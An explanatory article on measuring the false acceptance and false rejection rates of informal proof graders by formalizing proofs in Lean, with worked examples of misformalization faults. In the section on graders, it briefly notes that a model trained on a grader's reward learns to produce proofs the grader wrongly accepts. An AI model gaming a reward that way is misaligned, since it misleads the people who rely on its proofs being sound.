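# Using autoformalization to measure how accurately informal proof graders judge

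## What a proof grader does and what a formal check can settle

A proof grader is a person or program that reads a mathematical proof and judges whether it is correct. Teachers, competition markers and journal referees do this work, and language models now do it too, partly because other language models produce proofs faster than mathematicians can read them. Nearly all of these proofs are informal, meaning that they are written in the mixture of prose and symbols used in textbooks, though they can still be rigorous.

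Measuring a grader's accuracy is hard because it requires a more reliable verdict on the same proofs. Autoformalization, the machine translation of informal mathematics into a formal language, can provide one. Researchers translate the proofs into a language such as Lean, have a program check every inference, and count how often the grader disagrees with the result. The count is only as accurate as the translation, and the formal check settles less than it may seem to.

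### Graders and their answer keys

People use model graders for several purposes. One is to choose which of a model's many attempts at a problem to keep. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, tried this on problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. When their small grader chose among sixteen attempts, 35.9% of its choices were proofs that human markers had passed, against 32.4% for random choices. The gain is small, but it is the kind people hope for. Developers can also use a grader's verdict as the reward when they train a model to write proofs, but the model then learns to produce whatever the grader wrongly accepts. For teaching, *LeanSide* (2026) presents a system that comments on students' proofs step by step. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, built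 an automatic grader so that others could score new models on their Olympiad benchmark without hiring experts each time.

Automatic marking is close to solved for problems with short answers. The answer checker that Luong and colleagues built agreed with human markers on 791 of 800 answers. But a correct answer can come from flawed reasoning, and many Olympiad problems have no short answer. "Show that the sum of two even numbers is even" states its own conclusion, so every attempt, good or bad, ends on the same line. A proof is correct when each step follows from the ones before it, so someone has to read the steps.

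The usual answer key is therefore a set of expert marks. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 graders with doctoral-level training to mark more than 1,300 model-written proofs of 272 university problems. The marking took over 1,000 hours, or about three quarters of an hour per proof. The time required limits the size of such a key, and experts have to mark more proofs whenever new models start making new kinds of mistakes.

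Expert marks are also fallible. Gonzalez and colleagues gave each problem to two experts where they could and called in a third to settle disagreements. Experts may also miss errors, because the mistakes in model-written proofs are typically very subtle. Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, attributes this to models learning to produce text that looks like a proof. One of the graders that Gonzalez and colleagues tested, the language model Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. If the experts overlooked errors, the model is more lenient than this gap suggests, and if they were too strict, it is less so. Comparing the model's marks with the experts' cannot distinguish these cases or measure the experts' own accuracy.

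### One theorem in two languages

Lean is a proof assistant, which combines a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs with software that checks them. Leonardo de Moura started the project at Microsoft Research in 2013. Much of the software is there for convenience, to fill in routine steps, search for useful facts and let people write in a style fairly close to ordinary mathematics. Users don't have to trust most of this software, because Lean sends a stripped-down form of every finished proof to a small program called the kernel, which accepts or rejects it. Lean's reference manual describes the kernel as small enough for others to implement independently.

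Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems, because few people want to build mathematics from scratch. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* list 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems from 588 contributors.

Here is an informal proof of a very small theorem, that the sum of two even integers is even:

> Suppose m and n are even. Then m = 2s for some integer s, and n = 2t for some integer t. Adding them gives m + n = 2(s + t), so m + n is even.

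ZIB (2024), the Zuse Institute Berlin, uses the same theorem to introduce Lean to beginners. A compact Lean version, close to the one in that introduction, looks like this:

```lean
theorem even_sum (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨s + t, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines are the statement. They introduce two integers m and n and the assumptions that m is even and that n is even (named `hm` and `hn`). The conclusion follows the colon, and everything after `by` is the proof. The proof's first line uses the assumption about m to get an integer s such that m = s + s, which is Mathlib's definition of evenness. The next line does the same for n with an integer t. The last line gives s + t as the number whose double is m + n, and `omega`, an automatic procedure for integer arithmetic, proves the remaining algebra.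 The formal proof matches the informal one almost phrase by phrase.

One can translate only the statement, which comes before `by`, and put the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should be. Lean will then confirm that the statement is well formed and flag the missing proof. Or one can also translate the argument, which comes after `by`. *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* (Weng, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses "autoformalization" for both tasks, but the difference matters a great deal when the aim is to test a grader. Either task can be slow by hand. Weng and colleagues note that formalizing the Four Color Theorem took nearly five years and formalizing Kepler's conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took more than ten.

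Neither task is complete just because Lean accepts the result. A translation must also be faithful, meaning that it expresses the same mathematics as the original. For example, the Lean textbook has a theorem about the sum of two even natural numbers. The theorem is true, and the kernel accepts it. But it would be a misformalization of a claim about all integers, a well-formed statement of something else, because it leaves out the negative numbers.

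### What the kernel's acceptance does and does not establish

When the kernel accepts a proof, it establishes that the formal statement has a formal proof. "The proof is correct" could also mean that the original theorem is true, or that the informal argument given to the grader is correct, and the kernel's acceptance alone establishes neither.

Barring bugs in the checking software, the kernel establishes that the formal statement has a proof from the definitions and axioms in use. This establishes the original theorem only if the formal statement is faithful to it, which the kernel can't check because it has no access to what the mathematician meant. The Lean manual tells users to separate whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. To show that the informal argument is correct, the formal proof must also follow that argument step for step, or nearly so.

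A bad proof of a true theorem shows why the last requirement is there:

> Suppose m and n are even. Then m = 2k and n = 2k for some integer k. So m + n = 4k = 2(2k), which is even.

The conclusion is true and the algebra is correct, but the proof uses one letter, k, for two numbers, so it covers only the case where m and n are equal. No single k works for m = 2 and n = 4. Beginners make this mistake often enough that an annotated classroom proof, *Prove that the sum of two even integers is even*, includes a warning against it.

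Suppose a researcher translates the theorem into Lean and an automatic prover proves it immediately. ZIB notes that Lean's own search command finds a one-line proof from a fact already in Mathlib. The theorem is therefore true, but the argument in the box is still wrong. If the researcher scored graders against the prover's success, a grader that passed the bad proof would be marked correct.

Only the correctness of the argument tests a grader, because a model can know that a famous theorem is true without reading the proof. There are signs that model graders rely on surface cues like this. Gonzalez and colleagues found that some of their graders rewarded persuasive language that lacked logical soundness. If a faithful formal statement of the theorem is false, no correct proof exists, and a grader that accepted one has made a mistake. But most exercises ask for proofs of true theorems, and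 for those somebody has to check the argument.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tie the check to the argument by having a model write each sentence of a proof together with the Lean step that carries it out. In one of their examples, from group theory, the fifth of six steps asserts without justification that a certain operation leaves an element x unchanged. Lean accepts the first four steps and stops at the fifth, so the failure can be traced to a particular sentence. If the full Lean version passes, a second model must still confirm that the prose and the formal steps agree.

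### From formal checks to error rates

If an attempt to formalize a graded proof ends in a faithful formal proof that follows the argument, the informal proof receives the formal label "correct". If it ends in a confirmed error, such as the step "m = 2k and n = 2k" above, which fails for the pair 2 and 4, the label is "incorrect". Often the attempt ends in neither, and the proof is unresolved.

A failed formalization does not prove that the informal proof is wrong, because a correct proof can fail in Lean through a syntax mistake, a definition that Mathlib lacks or a prover that runs out of time. *LeanSide* tested its system on student proofs that had earned full credit in past exams, and its prover failed on some of them until the researchers added supporting lemmas. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured the problem more directly by having a separate language model reread 99 of their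 proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed one of the 52 proofs labelled correct and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. The language model can make mistakes, so the figure of 20 is not exact, but those mistakes alone are unlikely to explain so large a difference between the two groups. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues responded by discarding the proofs whose first failure lay in the formal code.

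Setting the grader's verdicts against the labels gives a small table, in which the letters stand for numbers of proofs.

| | Label: correct | Label: incorrect | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | A (rightly accepts) | B (false acceptance) | no score |
| Grader rejects | C (false rejection) | D (rightly rejects) | no score |

The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect proofs that the grader accepts, B / (B + D). The false rejection rate is the share of correct proofs that it rejects, C / (A + C). If a grader gives partial credit, its scores need a cut-off before they can be counted in the table. Gonzalez and colleagues count a score of 0.9 out of 1 as a pass, while Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, who use Olympiad marks, count only full marks as correct.

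Two rates are necessary because a single accuracy figure depends on what share of the proofs are correct. If 90% are correct, a grader that accepts everything is 90% accurate but has a false acceptance rate of 100%. In a less extreme case, one grader in the experiments of Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues was little better than chance at picking out good proofs. It accepted about 79% of a set of Olympiad proofs, of which human markers had passed only 30%. Even if it accepted every correct proof, it must also have accepted 49 of the 70 incorrect ones in each hundred, a false acceptance rate of at least 70%.

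### Miranda's objection

In the June 2026 blog post *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, Brando Miranda (2026) questions why model graders are needed if Lean can check proofs, and criticizes QEDBench in particular. He grants that the benchmark is careful work but rejects its premise. People use model graders because nobody can audit long arguments line by line, he argues, but in mathematics formalizing the argument removes that problem. In his view, the bottleneck is translating the statement. Given a faithful formal statement, finding a proof is the tractable part, and the kernel then checks it deterministically, whereas a panel of model graders can all be confidently wrong together. A judge is still needed to decide whether the formal theorem is the one people meant. He thinks a benchmark should measure that judgment, and that QEDBench, which doesn't use Lean because of annotation cost, instead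 measures the checking Lean can already do.

He is right that the kernel is a better authority than any panel of models, and that it does not help with the meaning of the statement. His advice seems sound if the aim is to learn whether a theorem is true. Recent events also support his advice. Boldt reports that a language model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, in May 2026, and that a Lean formalization followed within about a month. In July, OpenAI released a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory together with its formalization.

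But in Miranda's second step, an agent that receives the statement and finds its own proof shows only that the theorem holds. It doesn't show that the argument being graded is any good, whether that argument came from a student, a submitted paper, or a model in training. For the theorem about even numbers, his procedure succeeds immediately without revealing the error in the proof with the single k. Anyone who wants a verdict on an argument still has to translate that argument or read it.

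The other reply is that graders are meant for proofs whose formalization is too slow, too expensive or not yet possible. Researchers do the formal work once, to measure a grader on proofs they can formalize, and people can then use it on the others. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues apply the same reasoning to training. They need Lean only to build their data, and the resulting grader reads ordinary prose.

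The reply assumes that the formal labels are right and that a grader's error rates on proofs that Lean can handle carry over to proofs that it cannot. The evidence for carry-over is partial. After training on Lean-derived labels, the small grader of Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues reached 66.4% on human-marked Olympiad proofs, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The same model trained on human labels reached 57.0%. On another outside benchmark, of shorter solutions, the grader trained on human labels led by about eight points. These tests cover new problems and other people's marks, but Olympiad problems are within reach of formalization, so the results do not show how graders perform in fields where Lean is of little use. The researchers also caution that all the errors in their data come from one family of models, Claude, and a grader in use will encounter others.

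The reply also assumes that there are many proofs people want judged but that take too much work to formalize. At the moment there plainly are, including most student work and most of what models write in a day. If translating a whole argument faithfully took as little work as reading it, Miranda's conclusion would hold even for someone who cares about the argument and not just the theorem, and there would be little reason to measure the graders.

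## Choosing the proofs and how they get their labels

The most direct way to measure a grader's accuracy is to formalize proofs it has already judged and see where the formal labels differ from its verdicts. Researchers can also make their own proofs, by having a model write each step in both prose and Lean, so that the Lean version provides a label for the prose. Or they can translate a proof that Lean has accepted into prose and insert errors into some copies. Labels for these proofs take much less work to produce, but a grader's error rates on them may differ from those on the proofs people want judged. Formalizing proofs from a particular grader's own workload is therefore the better way to learn how far to trust it, when that is feasible.

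### Earlier uses of formal labels

Researchers first used autoformalization on informal reasoning for purposes other than testing graders. Zhou et al. (2024), in *Don't Trust*, used it to pick the right answer out of many attempts by a language model. The usual method, majority voting, takes the most common answer. Zhou et al. first rejected attempts whose formal versions contradicted themselves or the formalized problem, then took a majority vote among the rest. This beat plain majority voting by more than 12% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, later had Lean check only the most common answer and used the result as a training reward, so a flawed argument that reaches a verified answer still earns the reward.

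Three systems from 2025 labelled the reasoning as well. *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation* (Leang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to translate model-written solutions into Lean. A solution counted as verified if every step passed, as false if Lean refuted a step, and as an error if the translation did not run. These labels were used to select training data. *Safe* (2025) labelled individual steps. For example, when a solution turns one inequality into another, the system makes the old inequality the premise of a small Lean theorem and the new one its conclusion.

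In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided translation by having models write their solutions in formal notation. The logic solver Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle then labelled 40,000 steps. Models trained on these labels to judge steps also got better at judging steps written in prose. On ProcessBench, a benchmark of human-marked solutions, one model's score for telling correct steps from incorrect ones rose from 75.9 to 85.8 (guessing scores 50).

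These systems choose answers, rank solutions or produce training data for problems that end in an answer. None was built to score graders of open-ended proofs. Leang and colleagues came closest, in a side experiment where they annotated 54 solutions by hand. The Lean labels were clearly more accurate than those of a model judge, o1-mini, but they still disagreed with the annotations on 8 solutions (about 15%), compared with 19 for o1-mini. The sample included only solutions whose Lean translation had run. The split between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections is unclear because the published table gives the two judges different numbers of correct solutions for the same 54 cases.

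### Formalizing proofs that a grader has already judged

In this design, the researcher starts with informal proofs and the grader's recorded verdicts. Each proof then gets the formal label "correct" or "incorrect", or stays unresolved. The proofs and their errors are as natural as possible because they are the ones the grader judged, and the prose has no trace of Lean.

The drawback is the amount of work, and *GenLimitLib* (Li and Zhang, 2026) gives some idea of how much is involved. With help from a language model, Li and Zhang formalized results from 30 papers on "language generation in the limit", the theory of whether a program that sees examples from an unknown language can eventually produce new valid ones. Their library has more than 124,000 lines of Lean and fully covers 217 of the 405 claims it lists. They found that fourteen claims were inconsistent or contradicted as stated, and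 five more had a gap in the proof or were underspecified. A test of graders needs faults of this kind, but Li and Zhang were not testing graders and chose the papers and results themselves, so their figures can't be turned into an error rate for referees.

Li and Zhang also found and repaired a gap in a published proof by Charikar and Pabbaraju. That proof uses a procedure that inserts infinite sets into an ordered list. For each set, the procedure considers the groups made up of that set and any sets ahead of it in the list, and stores the group with the largest finite overlap. The proof includes the claim that the stored group remains the right one as the list grows. This claim fails for two infinite sets A and B with no elements in common. When A enters alone, no group has a finite overlap, so the procedure stores nothing for it. B then enters ahead of A, and the group of A and B has an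 overlap of size zero, which is finite. The procedure should now store that group for A, but A's entry stays empty. Li and Zhang showed that a bound on the size of the overlaps is enough for the rest of the argument, so the theorem and the algorithm did not have to change.

A grader who passed this proof accepted a false intermediate claim in a proof of a true theorem. By a strict standard the proof is incorrect, but a grader who forgives repairable gaps might call it correct. The researcher has to choose which standard to apply before formalization starts, or the label will depend on who attempts the repair.

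### Writing the prose and the Lean together

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues started from about 17,800 theorem statements, nearly all of which already existed in Lean, so they did not have to formalize the claims. For each statement, a model wrote a proof in paired sentences and Lean steps, without being asked to make mistakes and without seeing Lean's response. If it had seen the response, it would have repaired its mistakes or given up, and the genuine errors would have disappeared. After filtering, 10,634 proofs remained, with labels on 152,005 steps. About 40% of the proofs were incorrect.

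The errors are natural in that a model made them while trying to prove the theorem, but the prose is less natural. The instructions required each sentence to describe exactly one Lean step and the whole to read like a student's proof, and it is hard to do both. One proof about products of natural numbers opens with "We reason classically" and then mentions the decidability of equality, which makes sense in Lean but would be very odd in a competition script. The researchers screened the prose for words such as "tactic" and "compiler", but this sentence contains none of them.

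Prose that gives away the label is a bigger problem than prose that sounds like Lean. A model sometimes writes in the proof that its argument fails, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed incorrect proofs whose failing step contained phrases such as "does not follow". This filter removed 55.2% of the incorrect proofs from an earlier version of their procedure, but only 2.3% of those written without access to Lean's output. The filter missed some of these statements. For example, one theorem requires arbitrarily large numbers n with a certain divisibility property. In the attempted proof, the model proposes n = 1 and calls its next step "the weak point of this attempted construction", so a grader could reject the proof without following any of the mathematics.

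A grader can also guess the label from the source of the theorem. Among proofs of theorems from the NuminaMath collection, 3,978 were incorrect and 1,334 correct, while for the Lean-Workbook collection, 284 were incorrect and 4,787 correct. A grader that merely recognized each collection's style, accepting everything from Lean-Workbook and rejecting everything from NuminaMath, would have a respectable-looking false acceptance rate of about 7% and false rejection rate of about 22% on these proofs. In training, the researchers countered this by repeating proofs with the rarer label until each source was balanced. A test can use equal numbers of correct and incorrect proofs from each source, or report error rates separately for each.

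### Starting from a checked formal proof

A researcher can also work in the opposite direction, from a formal proof to prose. The researcher labels a faithful translation "correct" and a copy with an inserted error "incorrect", and knows exactly where the error is. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, point out that language models translate formal mathematics into prose far more accurately than they translate prose into formal mathematics. This method also lets researchers use advanced material that experts have already formalized.

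Jana and colleagues used this kind of translation to build LoCoBench, a collection of 58,913 theorems with proofs. It is meant to test autoformalization systems, so it needs only correct proofs. The formal proofs came from Mathlib, from a Lean library for computer science, and from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant. Jana and colleagues first split the libraries into self-contained files, one for each theorem. A coding agent then wrote each theorem and proof in prose, a second model judged whether the prose was faithful, and the agent revised it until it passed. The 771 test items consist of the Mizar theorems with the longest proofs in each field and 71 theorems from a textbook. Their prose proofs are about eight times as long as those in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, so they are much closer to research writing than word problems are.

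But Lean or Mizar has checked only the formal proof. If the prose skips or garbles a necessary step, the label "correct" is wrong, and a grader that rightly rejects the proof is counted as making a false rejection. Jana and colleagues say that there is no reliable way to check whether a formal proof follows a prose proof, and that model judges are much less reliable on proofs than on theorem statements. Their faithfulness filter relies on such a judge. Revising the prose until a model approves it may also favour text that models tend to accept, which would make a model grader's false rejection rate lower than it would be on ordinary writing.

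A change meant to insert an error may leave the step correct, as when 2(s + t) becomes 2(t + s). *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) avoids this by altering one assertion in a formalized problem and using Z3 to confirm that the altered version is not equivalent to the original. A proof needs a further check, because a step that Lean no longer accepts may still be true and may follow in some other way. The safest evidence is a counterexample. In the proof about even numbers, changing n = 2t to n = 2s reintroduces the classroom mistake, and the pair 2 and 4 is a counterexample.

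Kamoi and colleagues describe inserted errors as "artificial and unnatural". If a random change of sign is easier to spot than a gap in a plausible argument, the false acceptance rate will come out too low. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had a model rate the errors in their own proofs from 1, for something like a random symbol change, to 5, for a mistake a strong student might make. The same scale could be used to screen inserted errors. Lines after an inserted error may still rely on the original version, so that the proof contradicts itself in a way that real proofs seldom do. If only the incorrect copies have been through an editing model, its style will also mark them out, but having the same model make harmless changes to the correct copies would fix this.

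### Labels for whole proofs and labels for steps

Measuring false acceptance and false rejection rates requires only one label per proof, but labels on individual steps also show whether a grader rejected a proof for the right reason. In one proof from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, the Lean check fails at the fifth step, while two commercial models first flag an error at the sixth. With whole-proof labels, both models count as right. People find it hard to label steps consistently. Kamoi and colleagues report that the ProcessBench team discarded 30% of its annotated solutions because the annotators disagreed too much.

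Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues label the first failing step of a proof and every later one as incorrect, because the later steps build on something the proof has not established. They do this even when a later step is true. For example, the attempt that proposes n = 1 ends with the statement that 1 divides 1, which they label incorrect. They also label the last step incorrect when an argument stops before reaching its conclusion, even if everything in it is sound.

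Kamoi and colleagues check each step separately, given the premises and the earlier results. Suppose the premises are A, "A implies B" and "B implies C". A first step that derives B from A and "A implies B" passes. A second step that derives C from B and "A implies B" fails because it cites the wrong premise, even though C follows from the premises. Under this convention, an error in one step does not affect the labels of later steps. However, a proof that omits a case may contain no incorrect step, so the whole proof still needs a test for completeness.

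Whether an error is spread to later steps has a large effect on scores computed over steps. If a proof has 20 steps and the first error is in step 3, spreading the error labels 18 steps incorrect. A grader that marks only step 3 has found the mistake but is scored as missing 17 of the 18. Checking whether the grader located the first error is better, because that error usually falls in the same place under either convention. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did this when they tested their grader on PRMBench, a benchmark that marks only the faulty steps.

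Conventions also differ on steps that are true but lack justification. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues count these as errors, while ProcessBench does so only if the omission affects the validity of the solution. The grader's instructions should state the rule used to label the proofs. Otherwise, some of the grader's measured errors will be disagreements about how strict to be.

### Random samples and a blind formalizer

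A researcher who makes the proofs has all the labels before the grader reads anything, and can run the grader on every proof. If a grader has already judged the proofs, formalizing all of them usually takes too many resources, so the researcher should draw one random sample from the accepted proofs and another from the rejected ones.

Suppose a grader accepts 800 proofs and rejects 200, and that 80 of the accepted proofs and 150 of the rejected ones are incorrect. Its false acceptance rate is 80/230, or about 35%. A random sample of 100 accepted proofs will contain about 10 incorrect ones, which scales up to the correct total of 80. If the researcher instead picks the 100 that look easiest to formalize, perhaps only 2 will be incorrect. That scales up to 16, and the false acceptance rate appears to be 16/166, or about 10%. This estimate is too low by a factor of more than three, even if every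 formal check is correct. Sampling the accepted and rejected proofs separately ensures a large enough sample of each even when a grader rejects very few, but the calculation must then correct for the different fractions sampled.

If attempts to formalize a proof fail, it has to stay in the sample as unresolved, because replacing it with an easier one would bring back the same bias. Leang and colleagues warn that discarding a question after one failed translation favours simpler problems. About 30% of the 2,000 samples they analysed dropped out before Lean had checked any of the reasoning.

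The formalizer, whether a person or a model, should not know the grader's verdict, because translation involves choices about how to read a vague sentence, how long to keep trying, and whether a gap is small enough to fill. Effort alone can change the outcome, as when Leang and colleagues raised the share of translations that ran from 60% to 87% by letting the model try again up to five times using Lean's error messages. A formalizer who knows that the grader accepted a proof may try for longer and fill a gap like the one Li and Zhang found, or, knowing that the grader rejected it, may stop at the first failure and treat that as an error in the proof. Both habits bring the labels closer to the verdicts and make the grader look more accurate than it is. In the example above, if the formalizer silently repairs half of the 80 incorrect proofs that the grader accepted, the false acceptance rate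 falls from 35% to 21%.

As a precaution, the researcher can remove marks and comments from the proofs, mix the accepted and rejected ones together, and fix in advance the number of attempts and the rule about gaps. If the formalizer is a model, it should be a different model from the grader, because a model that misread a sentence while grading will probably misread it again while translating, even if the first verdict is hidden.

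## How a formal statement can differ from the original claim

Misformalizations, which are well-formed Lean statements that differ in meaning from the original, are common. In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had the coding agent Codex translate the 1,966 exercises of a graduate algebra textbook. Lean accepted at least part of the translation for 95.5% of the exercises, but a second model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged only 51.2% of Codex's files faithful. Nobody calibrated that judge against experts, so the 51.2% figure is rough, but faithful translation is clearly much harder than well-formed translation.

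### Too weak and too strong

A misformalization biases a grader's score in a direction that depends on whether the formal statement is weaker or stronger than the original. Here are two bad translations of the theorem that the sum of two even integers is even:

```lean
theorem too_weak (m : ℤ) (hm : Even m) : Even (m + m) := sorry
theorem too_strong (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) : Even (m + n) := sorry
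```

`too_weak` covers only the sum of an even number with itself, so it follows from the original theorem but does not imply it. `too_strong` omits the assumption that n is even. It implies the original theorem, but it is false because 2 + 1 is odd.

The flawed classroom proof, which sets m = 2k and n = 2k, is a valid proof of `too_weak`. A line-by-line translation of it passes the kernel, so the proof gets the label "correct". A grader that rightly rejected the proof is then charged with a false rejection and looks too strict, while a grader that wrongly accepted it is counted as correct.

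`too_strong` can make correct proofs look wrong. The usual proof writes n as 2t, but nothing in the formal statement provides such a t, so the formalization fails. Someone may then notice the counterexample 2 and 1, conclude that the theorem is false and label the proof "incorrect", which makes a grader that rightly accepted it look lenient.

The size of each effect depends on the mix of correct and incorrect proofs. The grader in the earlier example accepts 800 of 1,000 proofs, 80 of them wrongly, and rejects 200, 50 of them wrongly. Suppose that weak statements cause one in ten incorrect proofs to be labeled "correct", or that strong statements cause one in ten correct proofs to be labeled "incorrect". Suppose also that these errors are equally common among accepted and rejected proofs.

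| | Counted as rightly accepted | Counted as false acceptance | Counted as false rejection | Counted as rightly rejected | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 720 | 80 | 50 | 150 | 35% | 6% |
| Weak statements | 728 | 72 | 65 | 135 | 35% | 8% |
| Strong statements | 648 | 152 | 45 | 155 | 50% | 6% |

Weak statements raise the measured false rejection rate, and strong ones raise the measured false acceptance rate. Strong statements distort these rates far more here because there are 770 correct proofs and only 230 incorrect ones, so mislabelling a tenth of the correct proofs adds 77 to the incorrect group. Weak statements would cause more distortion if most of the proofs were incorrect.

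When formalization fails without producing a counterexample, a careful researcher treats the proof as unresolved, which in this example would leave both rates unchanged. A counterexample to the formal statement is more dangerous because it looks like a confirmed error. The researcher has to check that it also refutes the informal theorem, and the pair 2 and 1 does not, because 1 is odd.

### Dropped, added and contradictory conditions

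Mathematicians leave many conditions unstated, and a formal translation can easily omit them. In one problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is coloured red, and the task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks, describes an early translation that allowed the points to coincide. If they all do, there is only one red point, so the formal statement is false.

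Ammanamanchi and colleagues group missing hypotheses with missing conclusions, as omissions that make a statement weaker and easier to prove. But leaving out a hypothesis generally makes a statement stronger, because a theorem with fewer assumptions claims more.

A formal statement that drops a hypothesis is stronger than the original, but it can still be true. One of their main examples is a textbook exercise about a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V. It asks for a subspace U that meets the null space of T only at zero and that T maps onto the whole range of T. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". The theorem holds without that condition, which they describe as essential, because in any vector space the null space has a complement, and a complement has both properties. The omission can still make a label wrong, because a correct student proof that starts by choosing a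 finite basis of V doesn't prove the more general statement.

Omitting part of the conclusion makes a theorem weaker. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad requires a proof of an inequality and the cases where the two sides are equal. Several versions of the benchmark miniF2F include only the inequality, so a proof that gets the equality case wrong would pass. Dropping a condition on something the theorem says exists also weakens it. One exercise is to prove that every group of order 312 has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing 312 (a Sylow p-subgroup is a largest possible subgroup whose elements all have orders that are powers of p). The translation doesn't require p to be prime, so p = 1 satisfies it trivially.

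Added hypotheses also weaken a theorem. If a claim is about all real numbers x but the translation assumes x is nonzero, a proof that divides by x without handling the case x = 0 will pass.

In the extreme case, the hypotheses contradict each other, and the theorem is true whatever its conclusion because anything follows from a contradiction. For example, a 2011 Olympiad shortlist problem concerns an infinite periodic word whose smallest period is N. An early Lean version assumed that N is a period and that no smaller natural number is. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and every word has period 0 because shifting it by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so no word meets both assumptions.

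A problem in the FormalMath benchmark fails for a similar reason. It concerns a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms a_d with d dividing n add up to 2ⁿ. The translation also requires this for n = 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1.

If the assumptions in a formal statement contradict each other, requiring the formal proof to follow the graded argument may not expose the fault. An automatic procedure can use the contradiction to prove any step, including the false ones.

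### Quantifiers and special cases

"For every integer there is a larger integer" is true, but swapping the order of "for every" and "there is" gives "There is an integer larger than every integer", which is false. Moving "there is" to the front makes a claim stronger, because one object then has to work in all cases.

The opposite swap makes a claim weaker. Suppose an exercise is to prove that a sequence of functions converges uniformly, which means that for any tolerance a single N works for every x. If the translation lets N depend on x, it states only pointwise convergence. Students often prove pointwise convergence and believe they have proved uniform convergence, and all of those proofs could receive the label "correct".

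Models seem to get quantifiers wrong fairly rarely. Lee and colleagues used a judge to check about 10,400 files from six translation systems, and it reported a wrong quantifier 59 times and a missing hypothesis 1,639 times. These counts include files that Lean rejected.

A translation may also replace the general claim with a special case, like `too_weak` above, or with a step towards proving it. A 1981 Olympiad problem defines a function f of two variables, and the task is to find f(4, 1981). The miniF2F translation requires only the rule that gives f(4, y + 1) from f(4, y). Deriving that rule is most of the solution, but the answer also depends on a starting value, so a proof could derive the rule, start from the wrong number and still pass.

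Formal statements of even well-studied problems can differ from the originals. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that Aristotle, an AI prover, solved a formal version of Erdős Problem 124 that was weaker than the question Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the proof turned out to be trivial.

### Arithmetic that means something else in Lean

Some translations look right when read as ordinary mathematics but mean something different in Lean. *FormalRx* (2026), a classification of translation faults, lists these separately as implementation errors. They arise because operations in Lean return a value for every input of the right type. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, and 1/2 is 0 because division rounds down. Dividing a real number by zero also gives 0.

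In one benchmark problem, P = t² − 12t + 180 for t from 1 to 6, and the task is to find the t for which P is 160. The answer is t = 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. The translation makes t a natural number, so at t = 2 Lean evaluates 4 − 24 as 0 and P as 180. The formal statement that P = 160 exactly when t = 2 is therefore false, so a correct solution cannot pass.

Division causes the same trouble in a problem that asks for the smallest integer n with 1/2 < n/9. The answer is 5, but with natural-number division it becomes 9, because 1/2 rounds down to 0 and n/9 also rounds down to 0 until n reaches 9.

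In January 2026, a very good mathematician missed a fault of this kind. Prime Number Theorem And ... is a collaborative project to formalize results about prime numbers. The goal of its chapter *Tertiary explicit estimates* is to show that, for large n, the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to n is not "highly abundant", meaning that the divisors of some smaller number have at least as large a sum. One step needed an inequality containing the term n^(3/2).

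In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, Tao (2026) describes how GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, translated the inequality from the informal text. The result was well formed and "looked" right to him, so he accepted it, and the AI prover AlphaProof proved it very quickly. Several divisions in the statement then turned out to be natural-number divisions. Lean had rounded 3/2 down to 1, so n^(3/2) had become n.

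When n replaces n^(3/2), the value for n = 100 is 100 instead of the intended 1,000, and for n = 10,000 it is 10,000 instead of 1,000,000. The change makes the claim "X is at most n^(3/2)" stronger and the claim "X is at least n^(3/2)" weaker. If an inequality contains several such divisions, it may be hard to see whether the whole statement has become stronger or weaker.

Tao approved a repair that removed AlphaProof's proof, and he opened a new task for the intended inequality. He called the episode a minor speedbump because somebody would have found the mistake when trying to use the inequality elsewhere in the project. A researcher who labels separate proofs lacks this safeguard, since nobody builds on the formal theorems. Tao adds that a human formalizer might have noticed that the result was suspiciously easy to prove, but an automatic tool may not.

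### Wrong and empty definitions

When Mathlib lacks a concept, the formalizer has to define it, and an error in that definition can make the theorem wrong even if the theorem's own wording is correct. The early translation of the red midpoints problem had a second fault of this kind. Its definition of the red points paired each point with itself as well as with the others, so all 997 original points counted as red. For evenly spaced points on a line, this gives 1,993 red points instead of 1,991.

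Requiring the points to be distinct would have fixed only the first fault, making the statement true but too weak. A proof that mistakenly counted the original points as red would have passed. The later version of the benchmark corrects both faults.

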